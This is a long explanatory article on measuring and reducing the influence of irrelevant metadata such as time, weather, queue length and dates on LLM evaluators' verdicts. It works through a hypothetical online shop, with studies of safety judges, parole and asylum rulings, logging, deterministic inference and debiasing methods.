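Most replies are easy to judge and their verdicts rarely change, so testers can learn more from each run by choosing borderline replies. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9.

A sample with too many borderline replies overstates the effect in normal use unless the tester reweights it. Suppose half of the shop's 500 test replies are borderline, with an excess flip rate of 9%, and the other half are clear, with an excess of 1%. The average is 5%. If only 10% of the shop's real replies are borderline, the excess in service is

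0.1 × 9% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.8%.

The tester also has to decide what counts as borderline. Weng and colleagues counted a record as borderline when its strict and lenient human labels disagreed. Borderline records make up about 10% of ASSEBench, the safety benchmark they used, but half of the 300 records they took from it to test GPT-5.4-mini. After rewording, the model's excess was 3.8% on borderline records and 2.7% on clear ones. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it was 3.3% on borderline records and 3.7% on clear ones. Human disagreement therefore poorly predicted where these judges were unstable. The judge's own probabilities, or its verdicts over several reruns, should predict this better.

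The runs used to choose borderline replies shouldn't also count as the baseline, because that would exaggerate the effect.

A test also needs some replies that are easy to judge, because certain details can overturn even confident verdicts. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, decision models changed about half of the verdicts to which they had assigned a probability above 0.9.

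### A published protocol for safety judges

Weng and colleagues combined several of these controls in a protocol for judges of agent safety. They changed the wording of the safety policy and wanted verdicts to change if and only if the policy's meaning changed.

For the first requirement, a language model rewrote the policy by changing the grammar, swapping words for synonyms or moving exceptions to the front. Three people then compared each rewrite with the original on six points, such as how strict the rule was, what it covered and which verdict applied in case of doubt. A rewrite was certified only if all three agreed that it preserved all six points. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the researchers replaced the rest until every rewrite passed.

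Certification doesn't guarantee identical meaning. One example in the paper changes a ban on sharing "private information" without "verified authorization" into a ban on disclosing "confidential data" without "confirmed consent". A company's sales figures are confidential but aren't usually called private information, so a careful judge could treat the two rules differently. The process did catch larger changes. The annotators found all six points preserved in only 30% of cases for two kinds of rewrite meant to alter the emphasis, such as replacing "must not" with "should avoid".

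The control for the second requirement is the switch from a strict to a lenient policy described earlier. Under the strict policy, the judge should choose "unsafe" when in doubt, and under the lenient one it should lean towards "safe". Across five judges, 515 verdicts changed from unsafe to safe and only one changed the other way. This shows that the policy affects the verdicts, but the two policies differ so much that the test can't show whether subtle differences in policy would also affect them.

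The protocol also checks where the flips occur. Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if it happens under a certified rewrite on a record where the two human labels agree. The Policy Invariance Score combines the three results:

score = 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U],

with a minimum of 0. E is the excess flip rate under certified rewrites, or 0 if it is negative. D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the expected direction, and U is the share of all observed flips that are unreasonable.

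| Judge | E before clipping | D | U | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 99% | 18% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8% | 100% | 31% | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 100% | 31% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 100% | 43% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% to 26.6% | 100% | 29% | 0.03 to 0.41 |

The ranges for Gemini depend on whether its unreadable answers count as flips.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model tested, changed no more verdicts under rewording than on plain reruns. But it scored 0.54, which the researchers label "fragile". The whole deduction comes from U (5 × 0.3 × 0.31 ≈ 0.46). The researchers conclude that greater capability reduces sensitivity to rewording but doesn't remove the failures.

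That conclusion is doubtful, because U doesn't subtract rerun noise. It measures what share of the flips were unreasonable and not how many there were, so one unreasonable flip out of three counts slightly more than 31 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 6.3% of its verdicts on reruns, and many of its unreasonable flips may simply be noise. Three of the five kinds of rewrite were certified, and two thirds of the ASSEBench records in the sample used for this model were clear. If its flips were pure noise spread evenly over all of them, we would expect

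U = 3/5 × 2/3 = 40%,

and a score of 0.40. Its actual U was lower. A score of 0.54 is therefore compatible with a judge that doesn't react to rewording at all. GPT-5.4-mini also had an advantage, because only half of its ASSEBench records were clear, so evenly spread noise would have given it a U of 30%.

The weights also have a large effect on the score. With all the weight on the rewording test, GPT-5.6 Sol would score 1. Weng and colleagues say their weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 reflect their own view of how serious each failure is, and that nobody has yet checked them against real consequences. They chose the factor of 5 so that the worst result would be close to zero. When they tried 2,000 random sets of weights on the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini came first almost every time, but the order of the last two depended on how they treated Gemini's unreadable answers.

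They therefore recommend publishing the separate results alongside the score, so that readers who disagree with the weights can calculate their own score. The results go in a short form they call a Judge Card, which also lists the model version, test date, policy, records used, temperature, rules for reading answers, number of reruns, rerun noise and number of unreadable answers.

The card's date and policy entries are important because DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.28 in the original test, 0.48 when the researchers repeated it later with the same policy, and 0.66 with their second policy. The score also leaves out the study's administrative notes, so a judge could get a perfect score and still be affected by a version tag. If the shop adopted the card, it would need to add the excess flip rate, the net shift and their intervals separately for each field in its status line.

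## What the records of an evaluator in use can show

Suppose the online shop's logs show that its evaluator passes 84% of replies on Tuesday mornings and 72% on Friday afternoons. The status line could be the cause, but so could other differences between those hours, such as the customers' problems, the model version or the load on the provider's servers. Studies of human judges have the same problem, and two well-known findings about parole and asylum rulings looked much weaker after other researchers examined them. To learn whether the hour itself matters, the shop has to change the metadata deliberately or compare verdicts on the same replies.

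### How different cases can look like a different judge

Suppose the evaluator passes 90% of replies about simple refunds and 60% of replies about damaged goods, whatever the hour. If simple refunds make up 80% of the replies on Tuesday morning and 40% on Friday afternoon, the pass rates are

Tuesday: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%,

Friday: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%.

The pass rate falls by 12 points even though the evaluator treats both kinds of reply the same way all week. Statisticians call this confounding, because the mix of replies varies with the hour and also affects the verdict.

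The shop could compare simple refunds only with other simple refunds, and in this example the difference would disappear. But that works only for factors the shop has recorded. Customers who write late on a Friday may be in a hurry and leave out details, which makes a good reply harder to draft, and the log probably has no column for that.

The log may also leave out some replies. If staff answer the most urgent customers themselves whenever the queue is long, those cases never reach the evaluator, and the replies it judges on busy afternoons are no longer typical.

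### Parole rulings before and after a meal

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on requests for parole, that eight judges in Israel made over 50 days. Two food breaks split each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of refusing.

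The decline remained after adjustment for the seriousness of the crime, earlier prison terms and other facts in the file. The order of cases depended mainly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. But nobody had assigned the cases to their positions at random, so confounding was still possible.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge. They reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole. The boards also tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for lawyers, but they didn't report whether it was still as steep.

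Even if cases came in random order, a fall in favourable rulings during a session wouldn't prove that hunger or fatigue caused it, because the judge decides when the session ends. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge who wants to eat soon may put off a case that looks long until after the break. The session then ends with short cases, which are more often refusals. Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires and makes no errors, and the share of favourable rulings still fell steeply within each session.

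In the simulation, 36% of all cases end in a favourable ruling. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases and 46% of the unfavourable ones are short enough to start. The expected share of favourable rulings among the cases that still fit is therefore

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%.

This probably overstates the effect of planning. The figures of 12% and 46% match case lengths with a standard deviation of about 2 minutes. The real standard deviation was about 5 minutes, for which the same formula gives about 27%. The effect also depends on the judge being able to guess how long a case will take. When Glöckner removed that ability, the decline disappeared. A drop of only about 15% returned when the analysis also left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done in their graph.

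Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, argues that the effect is too large for any plausible psychological mechanism to produce. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a Cohen's d of 1.96, roughly the difference in height between young Dutch men and women. For comparison, Glöckner cites an experiment on mental fatigue in 23 laboratories that found a d of 0.04. Lakens's argument is a good reason to doubt that hunger or tiredness caused the whole decline, but we can't tell from it what the cause was.

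Two of the original researchers later worked on a study of new data from the same setting. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 rulings and found a fall from about 60% to about 30%, which is a d of about 0.7 by Glöckner's conversion. Eleven of the twelve case characteristics checked didn't vary with position, but prisoners who came later were less likely to have a lawyer. The decline didn't seem to depend on lawyers when the researchers analysed prisoners with and without one separately. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that time management was the main cause. A case's position may therefore affect the ruling, but about half as much as the original study suggested, and the cause is still unknown.

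Glöckner's argument also applies to software queues. Suppose the shop's system checks replies in batches with a time limit and moves long replies to the next batch. If long replies fail more often, failures will be more common at the start of each batch than at the end, even if the order has no effect on the evaluator's verdicts.

The shop can apply Lakens's objection by comparing the 12-point fall in its pass rate with the experiments described earlier, in which harmless notes changed a few verdicts in a hundred. A line of weather and queue data would probably not cause so large a fall, so the shop should first look for other explanations.

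### Outdoor temperature and asylum rulings

Weather seems easier to study than the order of cases, because nobody controls it. Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, examined about 207,000 US immigration cases from 2000 to 2004 and found that a 10°F (5.6°C) rise in outdoor temperature reduced decisions in favour of the applicant by 6.55% (about 1.1 percentage points), although the judges worked indoors with climate control.

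Much of this effect came from errors in the data. *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"* (Spamann, 2022) found that seven courts had been matched with weather data from the wrong city. The court in Arlington, Virginia, for example, was matched with the weather in Arlington, Texas. The researchers had also read Greenwich Mean Time as local time, so their "daytime" temperatures included part of the night. They had also counted withdrawn or abandoned applications, which made up 27% of the outcomes, as refusals by the judge.

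These and other corrections reduced the effect to 0.4 points, with a standard error of about the same size. When Spamann extended the data to 1990–2019, a 10°F rise was associated with a 0.3-point increase in asylum grants, opposite in direction to the original result.

In *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, Heyes and Saberian (2022) accepted several of the corrections but described their main results as "qualitatively unchanged". That conclusion depended on a new decision to exclude Chinese applicants, who made up about a quarter of the cases. Heyes and Saberian argued that a special law made these cases different.

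Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, sided with Spamann. If the law had left judges less discretion over Chinese applicants, asylum grant rates for those applicants should have varied less from judge to judge, but they varied just as much as the rates for other applicants. Roodman also found that a similar effect on California parole decisions in 2012–15 didn't hold up in 2016–19. He concludes that selective publication, or some other filtering of results, is the only viable explanation for the original finding.

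Research on temperature and court decisions elsewhere is mixed. Roodman cites a study in New South Wales that found essentially no effect on criminal cases, and one in Texas that found fewer dismissals on days above 90°F. For the shop, the asylum dispute mainly shows that a large log can still mislead. The study had more than 200,000 records, but its result still suffered from misread times and from outcomes that weren't the judge's decisions.

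### Comparing decisions made at the same hour

A better comparison keeps the hour the same and varies only the suspected cause. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, used data on 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care. In earlier pilot data, the ratings had varied over the day in a way that looked like fatigue, but the researchers did not treat this as evidence of fatigue because the mix of patients also changes during the day.

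Instead, they compared nurses who took calls in the same afternoon hours. Some had started in the morning and had worked for an average of 6.5 hours, while others had worked for only 0.6 hours. Incoming calls went to either group almost at random, so the patients should have been similar. The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks. They fixed their hypotheses and data selection rules before they had access to the new records. In every main test, the data favoured no effect over the predicted effect by a factor of more than 22.

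Another way to check for confounding is to use an outcome that doesn't depend on the decision-maker's opinion. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of credit officers at a bank, tested whether loan repayment rates varied with the time of the decision. If they did, riskier applications might be arriving at certain hours. Staff at the shop could check a random sample of replies from each period against the order records, without seeing the time or the evaluator's verdict. If more of Friday's replies promise the wrong refund, a good evaluator should have a lower pass rate on Fridays.

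### Replaying stored prompts with different metadata

Unlike a court, a shop can have the same judge decide the same case again. It can take stored prompts from both periods, swap their status lines and send every version to the evaluator in random order. The pass rates below are invented.

| | Tuesday status line | Friday status line |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's replies | 84% | 83% |
| Friday's replies | 76% | 75% |

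Changing the status line lowers the pass rate by one point, and changing the replies lowers it by eight. In live use, the evaluator passed 72% of Friday's replies, compared with 75% in the replay. The replay therefore accounts for 9 points of the 12-point drop between Tuesday and Friday. The other 3 must come from something the replay didn't reproduce, such as server load or late answers on Friday, or from rerun noise.

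The unchanged prompts need to be sent again too, because the logged verdicts come from a different time. Replaying Friday's prompts on Monday can't recreate Friday's server load, and any date the provider adds on its servers will be Monday's. If the provider has replaced the model since Friday, the results describe the new evaluator, not the one that gave the logged verdicts.

A replay also reuses the original drafts, so the eight points for the replies include any effect of the status line on the drafting model. To measure that effect, the shop would have to generate new drafts for the same customers with each status line.

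### Random values on a small share of traffic

The shop can also test the effect of metadata on live traffic. For 2% of replies, the software could ignore the real queue length and show the evaluator either "4 replies waiting" or "312 replies waiting" at random. The two groups should then be similar in their customers, hours, model versions and server load, and in anything nobody thought to record. A difference in pass rates larger than chance would explain would therefore be due to the number.

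The software must choose the number separately for each reply. If it chose one number for all of Friday and another for Tuesday, the number would again vary with everything else that differed between those days. The shop should also include every reply in the comparison, even when the answer was late or unreadable. Leaving those out could create the kind of selection that Glöckner found in the parole data.

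Small effects take a lot of traffic. If about 80% of replies pass, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points requires

2 × 7.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02² ≈ 6,300

replies in each group. A shop with 10,000 replies a day would need about nine weeks at 2% of traffic. For a difference of five points, about 1,000 replies per group would be enough, or ten days.

With one verdict per reply, this method can detect a net shift but not flips that cancel out. To find those, the shop could send a second copy of the prompt with the other number at the same moment and compare the two verdicts. It would act only on the verdict from the real prompt, so the test wouldn't affect customers. This doubles the cost of evaluating the selected replies, and the shop would still need reruns to measure the noise.

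Random values are safe only for fields the rubric treats as irrelevant, because a false value in a relevant field could turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

### The same items at every hour

To test whether the provider's servers behave differently at busy hours, which replays and random metadata cannot show, the shop needs to send a fixed set of items, such as 200 stored replies, every three hours. The text, including the status line, stays exactly the same, so any change beyond rerun noise must come from the provider's side, such as server load, a new model version or a hidden date. The study that sent GPT-4o one physics question every three hours used this design, but GPT-4o was solving the problem rather than acting as an evaluator.

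The timing of a change in the results helps to distinguish the possible causes. A new model version would probably change the results on a particular day and keep them changed. An effect of load should come and go with busy hours, and the effect of a hidden date can change only once a day. The set of replies should include both borderline and clear ones.

For a claim about Friday afternoons, the number of weeks matters more than the number of replies. One week contains one Friday afternoon, and a server fault on that day could affect all 200 verdicts. Twelve weeks provide twelve Friday afternoons, which is still a small sample.

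Scale's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* reports that results from the same test, in which LLM judges compared two AI agents, changed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. A company that fixes only the questions can't easily tell whether such a change came from the judges or from different answers by the agents, so the fixed set has to include the answers too.

| Method | Effect of the status line | Effect of load or a new model version | Effect of different replies |
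|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing logs by hour | Mixed with the others | Mixed with the others | Mixed with the others |
| Replay with edited metadata | Detects it | Misses load | Separates it |
| Random values on live traffic | Detects a net shift | Balances it between groups | Balances it between groups |
| Fixed items at all hours | Misses it | Detects it | Removes it |

### What to log

The most important record is the full rendered prompt, the text after the software fills in every field and applies the template. A copy of the template and the item isn't enough, because content can disappear when the software combines them. AI in Testing Daily's *Enforcing Input Assurance for LLM-Based Evaluation Pipelines* (2026) warns that such software routinely drops records of tool calls, so judges evaluate blank steps. It recommends checking the rendered prompt for the required content, stopping if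 any is missing, and giving the judge exactly the text that passed the check.

Suppose the shop's software cuts prompts at a certain length, and Friday's long conversations push the order record past the limit. The evaluator can't confirm the €60 refund without the record, so it fails more replies on Fridays. From the log alone, the time would seem to affect the evaluator, but the rendered prompts would show that the record was missing.

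With a hosted model, the shop can save only the request it sent, and the provider may add text before that request reaches the model. The shop can partly make up for this by asking the model once a day, in a separate request, for the current date and its knowledge cutoff. The answers aren't fully reliable, but a sudden change in them is a reason to look for a change in the model or its hidden prompt.

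The shop also needs these records for each verdict:

- The model version, the temperature and any other settings.
- The raw answer, the recorded verdict and the version of the parser.
- Separate times, with a time zone, for the customer's message, the request to the evaluator and the answer. The asylum data show why, since the researchers misread the time zone and, as Roodman notes, took the date on which a case was completed for the date of the hearing.
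- Whether the verdict came from the evaluator, a timeout rule or a member of staff. Without this, the shop could repeat the mistake of counting withdrawn applications as refusals.
- The rule that decided when the reply was judged, and its position if the evaluator handles several replies in one conversation.
- Any metadata value that the software chose at random, alongside the real value.

Rendered prompts contain customers' names and orders, so a shop may not want to keep all of them for long. If it stored a random sample, it could still replay those prompts. A hash, which is a short code calculated from the text, takes little space and shows whether two prompts differ, but it doesn't show how they differ and can't be used for a replay.

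### Guidance on auditing

Google published a method for auditing LLM judges in October 2026. As *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes it, teams should run the judge several times on the same output, compare its verdicts with those of human experts, and use several judges or models instead of one.

Google recommends that the comparison with experts use a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. If 90% of the shop's replies are correct, an evaluator that passes every reply agrees with a perfect human reviewer 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of this kind, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which here is also 90%, and gives the evaluator a score of zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments and also concluded that simple agreement overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad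 ones.

Lagonsin's account doesn't mention metadata, and an evaluator could do well on all three parts of it even if the status line influenced its verdicts. Repeated runs with the same line can give stable verdicts, and several models that read the same line may shift in the same direction. Human labels could show that the evaluator makes more mistakes on Fridays, but not why. The NAAIMES guidance discusses metadata, but a recorded timestamp doesn't show whether the time affected the verdict.

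## Removing the influence of irrelevant context

The surest way for the online shop to stop the weather from affecting its evaluator's verdicts is to leave the weather out of the prompt. If it can't, the shop can make the computation repeatable, combine verdicts from several prompts, or instruct or train the evaluator to ignore the detail. These remedies act less directly. Much of the evidence for them concerns other biases, and none of it concerns weather or a stated queue length.

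### Keeping the detail out of the prompt

The status line "Friday 16:52, rain, 312 replies waiting" may be useful to staff, so the shop can store it in the log beside each verdict instead of in the evaluator's prompt. The evaluator can't react to words it never reads. But the queue could still affect verdicts in other ways, because the drafting model may still read the queue count and the load on the servers stays the same.

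Deleting the line also changes the prompt, so it may flip some verdicts. If the line had an excess flip rate of 4%, like some of the harmless notes described earlier, about 12 of the 312 waiting replies would get a different verdict. The shop should check a sample of the new verdicts against staff labels before relying on them.

Judging each reply in a fresh conversation removes the influence of earlier cases, which made several judges more lenient, but the model has to read the rubric again for every reply. If the rubric takes 1,000 tokens and each reply with its order record takes 300, fifty replies contain 16,000 tokens of new text in one conversation and 65,000 in separate conversations. Servers that store earlier calculations can avoid most of the extra work, but only for prompts that start with the same text. The shop's status line sits above the rubric and keeps changing, so deleting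 it would also reduce the computation needed for fresh conversations.

A date that the chat template inserts is harder to remove, but a developer who runs the model can set it to a constant. Zahran and colleagues explain that Llama's template accepts a date as a setting. With other templates, the developer may have to override the system prompt or edit the template. Customers of a hosted model can't do this when the provider adds the date on its servers.

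### Why a pinned date doesn't make verdicts correct

Suppose the evaluator, at temperature zero, wrongly fails the €60 reply for 30% of dates. With the real date in the prompt, it makes this mistake on about three days in ten. If the shop puts the same date in every prompt, the evaluator makes the mistake either every day or never. The verdict is repeatable, but the shop can't tell whether it is right without checking the refund. Over many replies, an arbitrarily chosen date gives the same accuracy on average as the changing date.

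Pinning is still useful for comparisons because it lets the shop test two versions of its rubric on the same replies with the same date. However, the version that does better on that date may do worse on another, just as two models swapped places on a benchmark between 26 and 27 June. For an important decision, the shop should repeat the comparison under several pinned dates and average the results.

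The choice of date also affects accuracy. When Zahran and colleagues used 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which a badly configured clock might supply, accuracy changed by between −6.2 and +5.2 percentage points, much as it did with random dates. Some implausible dates made the Llama models refuse to answer, so a recent date is safer. The researchers recommend recording the pinned date with every result, because the score still depends on it.

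### Making the computation repeatable

An organisation that runs its own model can also stop other requests in the batch from affecting a verdict by using batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, has a single setting that turns them on, described in its documentation page *Batch Invariance*. The feature is in beta and works on certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors. LMSYS offers a similar option in SGLang.

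The main drawback of batch-invariant kernels is that they are slower, because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work for each batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that these kernels reduced the number of tokens generated per second by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) showed that one request that needs a repeatable answer can slow down all the others in its batch.

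| Test | Ordinary kernels | Batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines: 1,000 short answers from a model with 8 billion parameters | 26 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Zhao and colleagues: 300 requests sampled from real traffic, sent to a model with 235 billion parameters | 37 seconds | 124 seconds |
| *LLM-42*: 11 requests at once, one of which needs a repeatable answer | about 940 tokens per second | about 415 tokens per second |

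Zhao and colleagues propose a faster method. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system, CoRun, therefore reads each prompt alone and generates answers in batches of a fixed size, filling empty places with dummy entries. It generated 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels did. The method works best on a busy server, and it was slower than batch-invariant kernels when there was only one active request and more than 64 places to fill.

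To check that CoRun's answers were repeatable, the researchers ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first alone and then in a batch of 32. Every token matched. The researchers also compared the exact probability of each chosen token, which would usually reveal a rounding difference long before it changed a word. This comparison matters because the answers were at most eight tokens long, which seems too short to rely on matching tokens alone. The answers about Richard Feynman described earlier first diverged at the 103rd token.

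The guarantee holds only while the hardware, the software and the way the model is split across processors stay the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that batch-invariant kernels don't provide this guarantee when the number of processors sharing a model changes. Some verdicts could therefore still change when a shop adds processors for the Christmas rush.

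Repeatable computation also doesn't stop the words in the prompt from affecting the verdict. If "312 replies waiting" makes the evaluator fail a reply, it will fail that reply every time. Slower software can also make a real queue longer. If the shop's server normally checks 100 replies a minute and loses 56% of its capacity, as in the *LLM-42* test, clearing 312 replies would take about seven minutes instead of three, and more verdicts would arrive after the time limit.

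Batch-invariant kernels are probably most useful in testing. Combined with temperature zero, they eliminate rerun noise, so any verdict flips between two prompts come from the difference in their text.

### Averaging over contexts or judges

If a detail has to stay in the prompt, the shop can judge each reply under several values of it and combine the verdicts. In the model used earlier, a context adds b to every item's log-odds of a pass and also adds or subtracts a random amount s. If the random parts are independent, averaging the log-odds over m contexts gives

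average shift = b + a random part of typical size s/√m.

With b = 0.3 and s = 0.9, averaging over nine contexts reduces the random part from 0.9 to 0.3. The shared part stays at 0.3 however many contexts are used. Averaging therefore helps if the status line flips verdicts at random, as dates seem to, but not if every version of the line makes the evaluator stricter.

Taking a majority vote can even magnify a shift that every run shares, because it makes the more likely verdict win more often. Suppose the status line lowers a borderline reply's chance of passing a single run from 55% to 45%, and the runs are independent. If the shop runs each prompt nine times and takes the majority verdict, the reply passes 62% of the time without the line and 38% with it, a difference of 24 points instead of 10.

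Using opposite values of a detail removes more of its effect, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The effect of mentioning the detail at all remains. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, using opposite values would have removed nearly all of the effect of reports of success and failure, but almost none of the effect of product reviews.

Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay from the Collective Intelligence Project, warns that repeated runs and panels of different judges can reduce random variation but don't correct a bias that most of the judges share. Unfavourable cues lowered the scores that all seven judges gave in tests by Xu and colleagues, so a panel of those seven would also have given lower scores. Letting the judges discuss the case before they vote may make the bias worse. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, cites work by Ma and colleagues (2025)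 in which adding more perspectives amplified certain biases.

Soumik tested a simple way to average out position bias. Five judges compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the result was a tie if a judge's two verdicts disagreed. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary conversations with human preferences, this raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, so the rule discarded a correct verdict whenever a judge's two verdicts disagreed.

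The shop would do better to send replies to staff when the evaluator's two verdicts disagree. In the invented test of 500 replies, the verdicts with and without the weather line differed on 45. Staff would check these 45, and the evaluator's verdict would stand for the other 455. This doubles the cost of running the evaluator, and it can't catch replies that the evaluator gets wrong under both prompts.

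### Telling the judge to ignore the detail

An instruction such as "Ignore the time, the weather and the queue" is easy to add, but it may not work. The Collective Intelligence Project told judges choosing between two answers to "avoid any position biases". Padolsey reports that when the answers were labelled (A) and (B), this instruction made the judges favour the second answer more often, by over 5 percentage points. It had different effects with other labels. Padolsey gives no confidence interval for the increase, so its exact size is uncertain.

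Jiang and colleagues note that, on mathematics problems containing a distracting sentence, even the best combination of prompting techniques in an earlier study by Shi and colleagues left accuracy well below its level without that sentence. They propose having the model identify the irrelevant sentences, then rewrite the problem without them before solving it. They report that this significantly improved accuracy for GPT-3-series models. An evaluator could use the same method, though the filtering model would still have to read the irrelevant text.

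More structured instructions have helped some judges. Soumik tested a strategy in which the judge scores each answer on five criteria and reasons step by step, then repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order. The strategy raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed.

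Higher agreement didn't always mean less bias. Soumik also measured how much more often judges preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 at first, on a scale where 1 means it always chose the formatted version. The combined strategy improved agreement the most but raised this score to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised agreement less, to 65.2%, but lowered the score to 0.49. If the shop's evaluator becomes more accurate after a change of instructions, the shop still has to test separately whether the status line affects its verdicts.

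The results from Padolsey and Soumik concern position, length, formatting and self-preference rather than timestamps or queue counts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* is closer to the shop's problem because it tested irrelevant labels. Its protocol, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge collect its evidence before it decides:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support them.
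2. It may no longer change the notes. Using only these, it gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on every criterion.
3. It adds up the scores and returns a verdict that refers to the notes.

In one test, five small open models compared two summaries with false labels and then saw the true labels. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with a plain prompt, 76% to 82% with a prompt that listed the four criteria but didn't fix the notes in advance, and 5% to 22% with Proof-Before-Preference.

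Part of this improvement may come from ties, because a judge that calls a tie both times counts as stable. The two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so a tie was usually the right verdict. Even without labels, judges using the plain prompt almost never called a tie, while those using Proof-Before-Preference called one in 82% to 94% of comparisons. The shop's evaluator has to choose between pass and fail, so it might benefit much less. The study also gives no confidence intervals, and the printed prompt shows the labels while the judge is still writing its notes.

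### Training for identical verdicts

A company that trains its own evaluator can try to remove the influence from the model itself. The simplest method is to randomize the irrelevant details in the training prompts. If the shop in the earlier example with temporary workers replaces each real queue count with a random one, long queues no longer predict bad replies.

The shop can also penalise differences directly. For each training reply, it creates two prompts with different irrelevant contexts, c and c′, and trains the model to minimise

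error on the correct verdict + λ × [P(pass | c) − P(pass | c′)]².

The second term is zero when the two probabilities are equal, as the invariance condition requires. λ sets the weight of this term relative to getting the verdict right. The training data should also include pairs in which a relevant detail changes, such as a refund of €50 instead of €60, so that the evaluator learns to respond to such changes.

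Some evidence suggests that changing the training data can help. Soumik cites Park and colleagues (2024), who used debiased data to reduce bias in fine-tuned evaluators. But training on random queue counts may not protect the shop from a new field, such as a ticket number, because a specialised evaluator's training can be narrow. The safety guard TS-Guard, for example, became much less reliable when familiar actions appeared in a new format. The shop would therefore need to test new fields even after training, and to repeat the training whenever it changed the underlying model.

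### When the rubric needs the context

Removing too much context causes a different kind of error. Without timestamps, for example, the evaluator can't enforce a 24-hour limit on replies. In the study by Alloula and colleagues, a filter that removed all added text would also have lost the improvement from correct explanations.

Deleting a field such as the time does more harm than good if enough replies can't be judged properly without it. Suppose 5% of replies need the time, and the evaluator is right about 90% of these when it sees the time and 50% when it doesn't. On the other 95%, suppose seeing the time causes one extra mistake per 100 replies. Deleting it would prevent mistakes on 0.95% of all replies but cause them on 2%, so keeping it is better. If only 1% of replies needed the time, deleting it would prevent mistakes on 0.99% and cause them on 0.4%. With these error rates, deleting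 the time helps only if fewer than about 2.4% of replies need it.

The shop can often avoid this choice by giving the evaluator the fact that the rubric needs instead of the raw detail.

| Detail | If the rubric doesn't need it | If the rubric needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 16:52 | Store it in the log | "Reply sent 25 hours 42 minutes after the customer's message" |
| Rain | Store it in the log | "Delivery warning required: yes" |
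| 312 replies waiting | Store it in the log | "Shorter replies allowed: yes" |
| Today's date | Pin it | The date on which the reply was sent |

Ordinary software can work out the first three facts and enforce the 24-hour limit without an LLM. It can't easily decide whether a reply explains a delay politely, so some criteria will still need context. The shop can use separate prompts to check the refund amount and the explanation of the delay. Both contain the reply and the order record, but only the prompt about the delay contains the times. This requires an extra call for each reply, but the time can no longer affect the verdict on the €60.

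Before removing a field, the shop should also test a case where that field ought to matter. For example, it could change a reply's recorded delay from 23 hours to 25. If the evaluator still passes the late reply without the field, the rubric may need that field.
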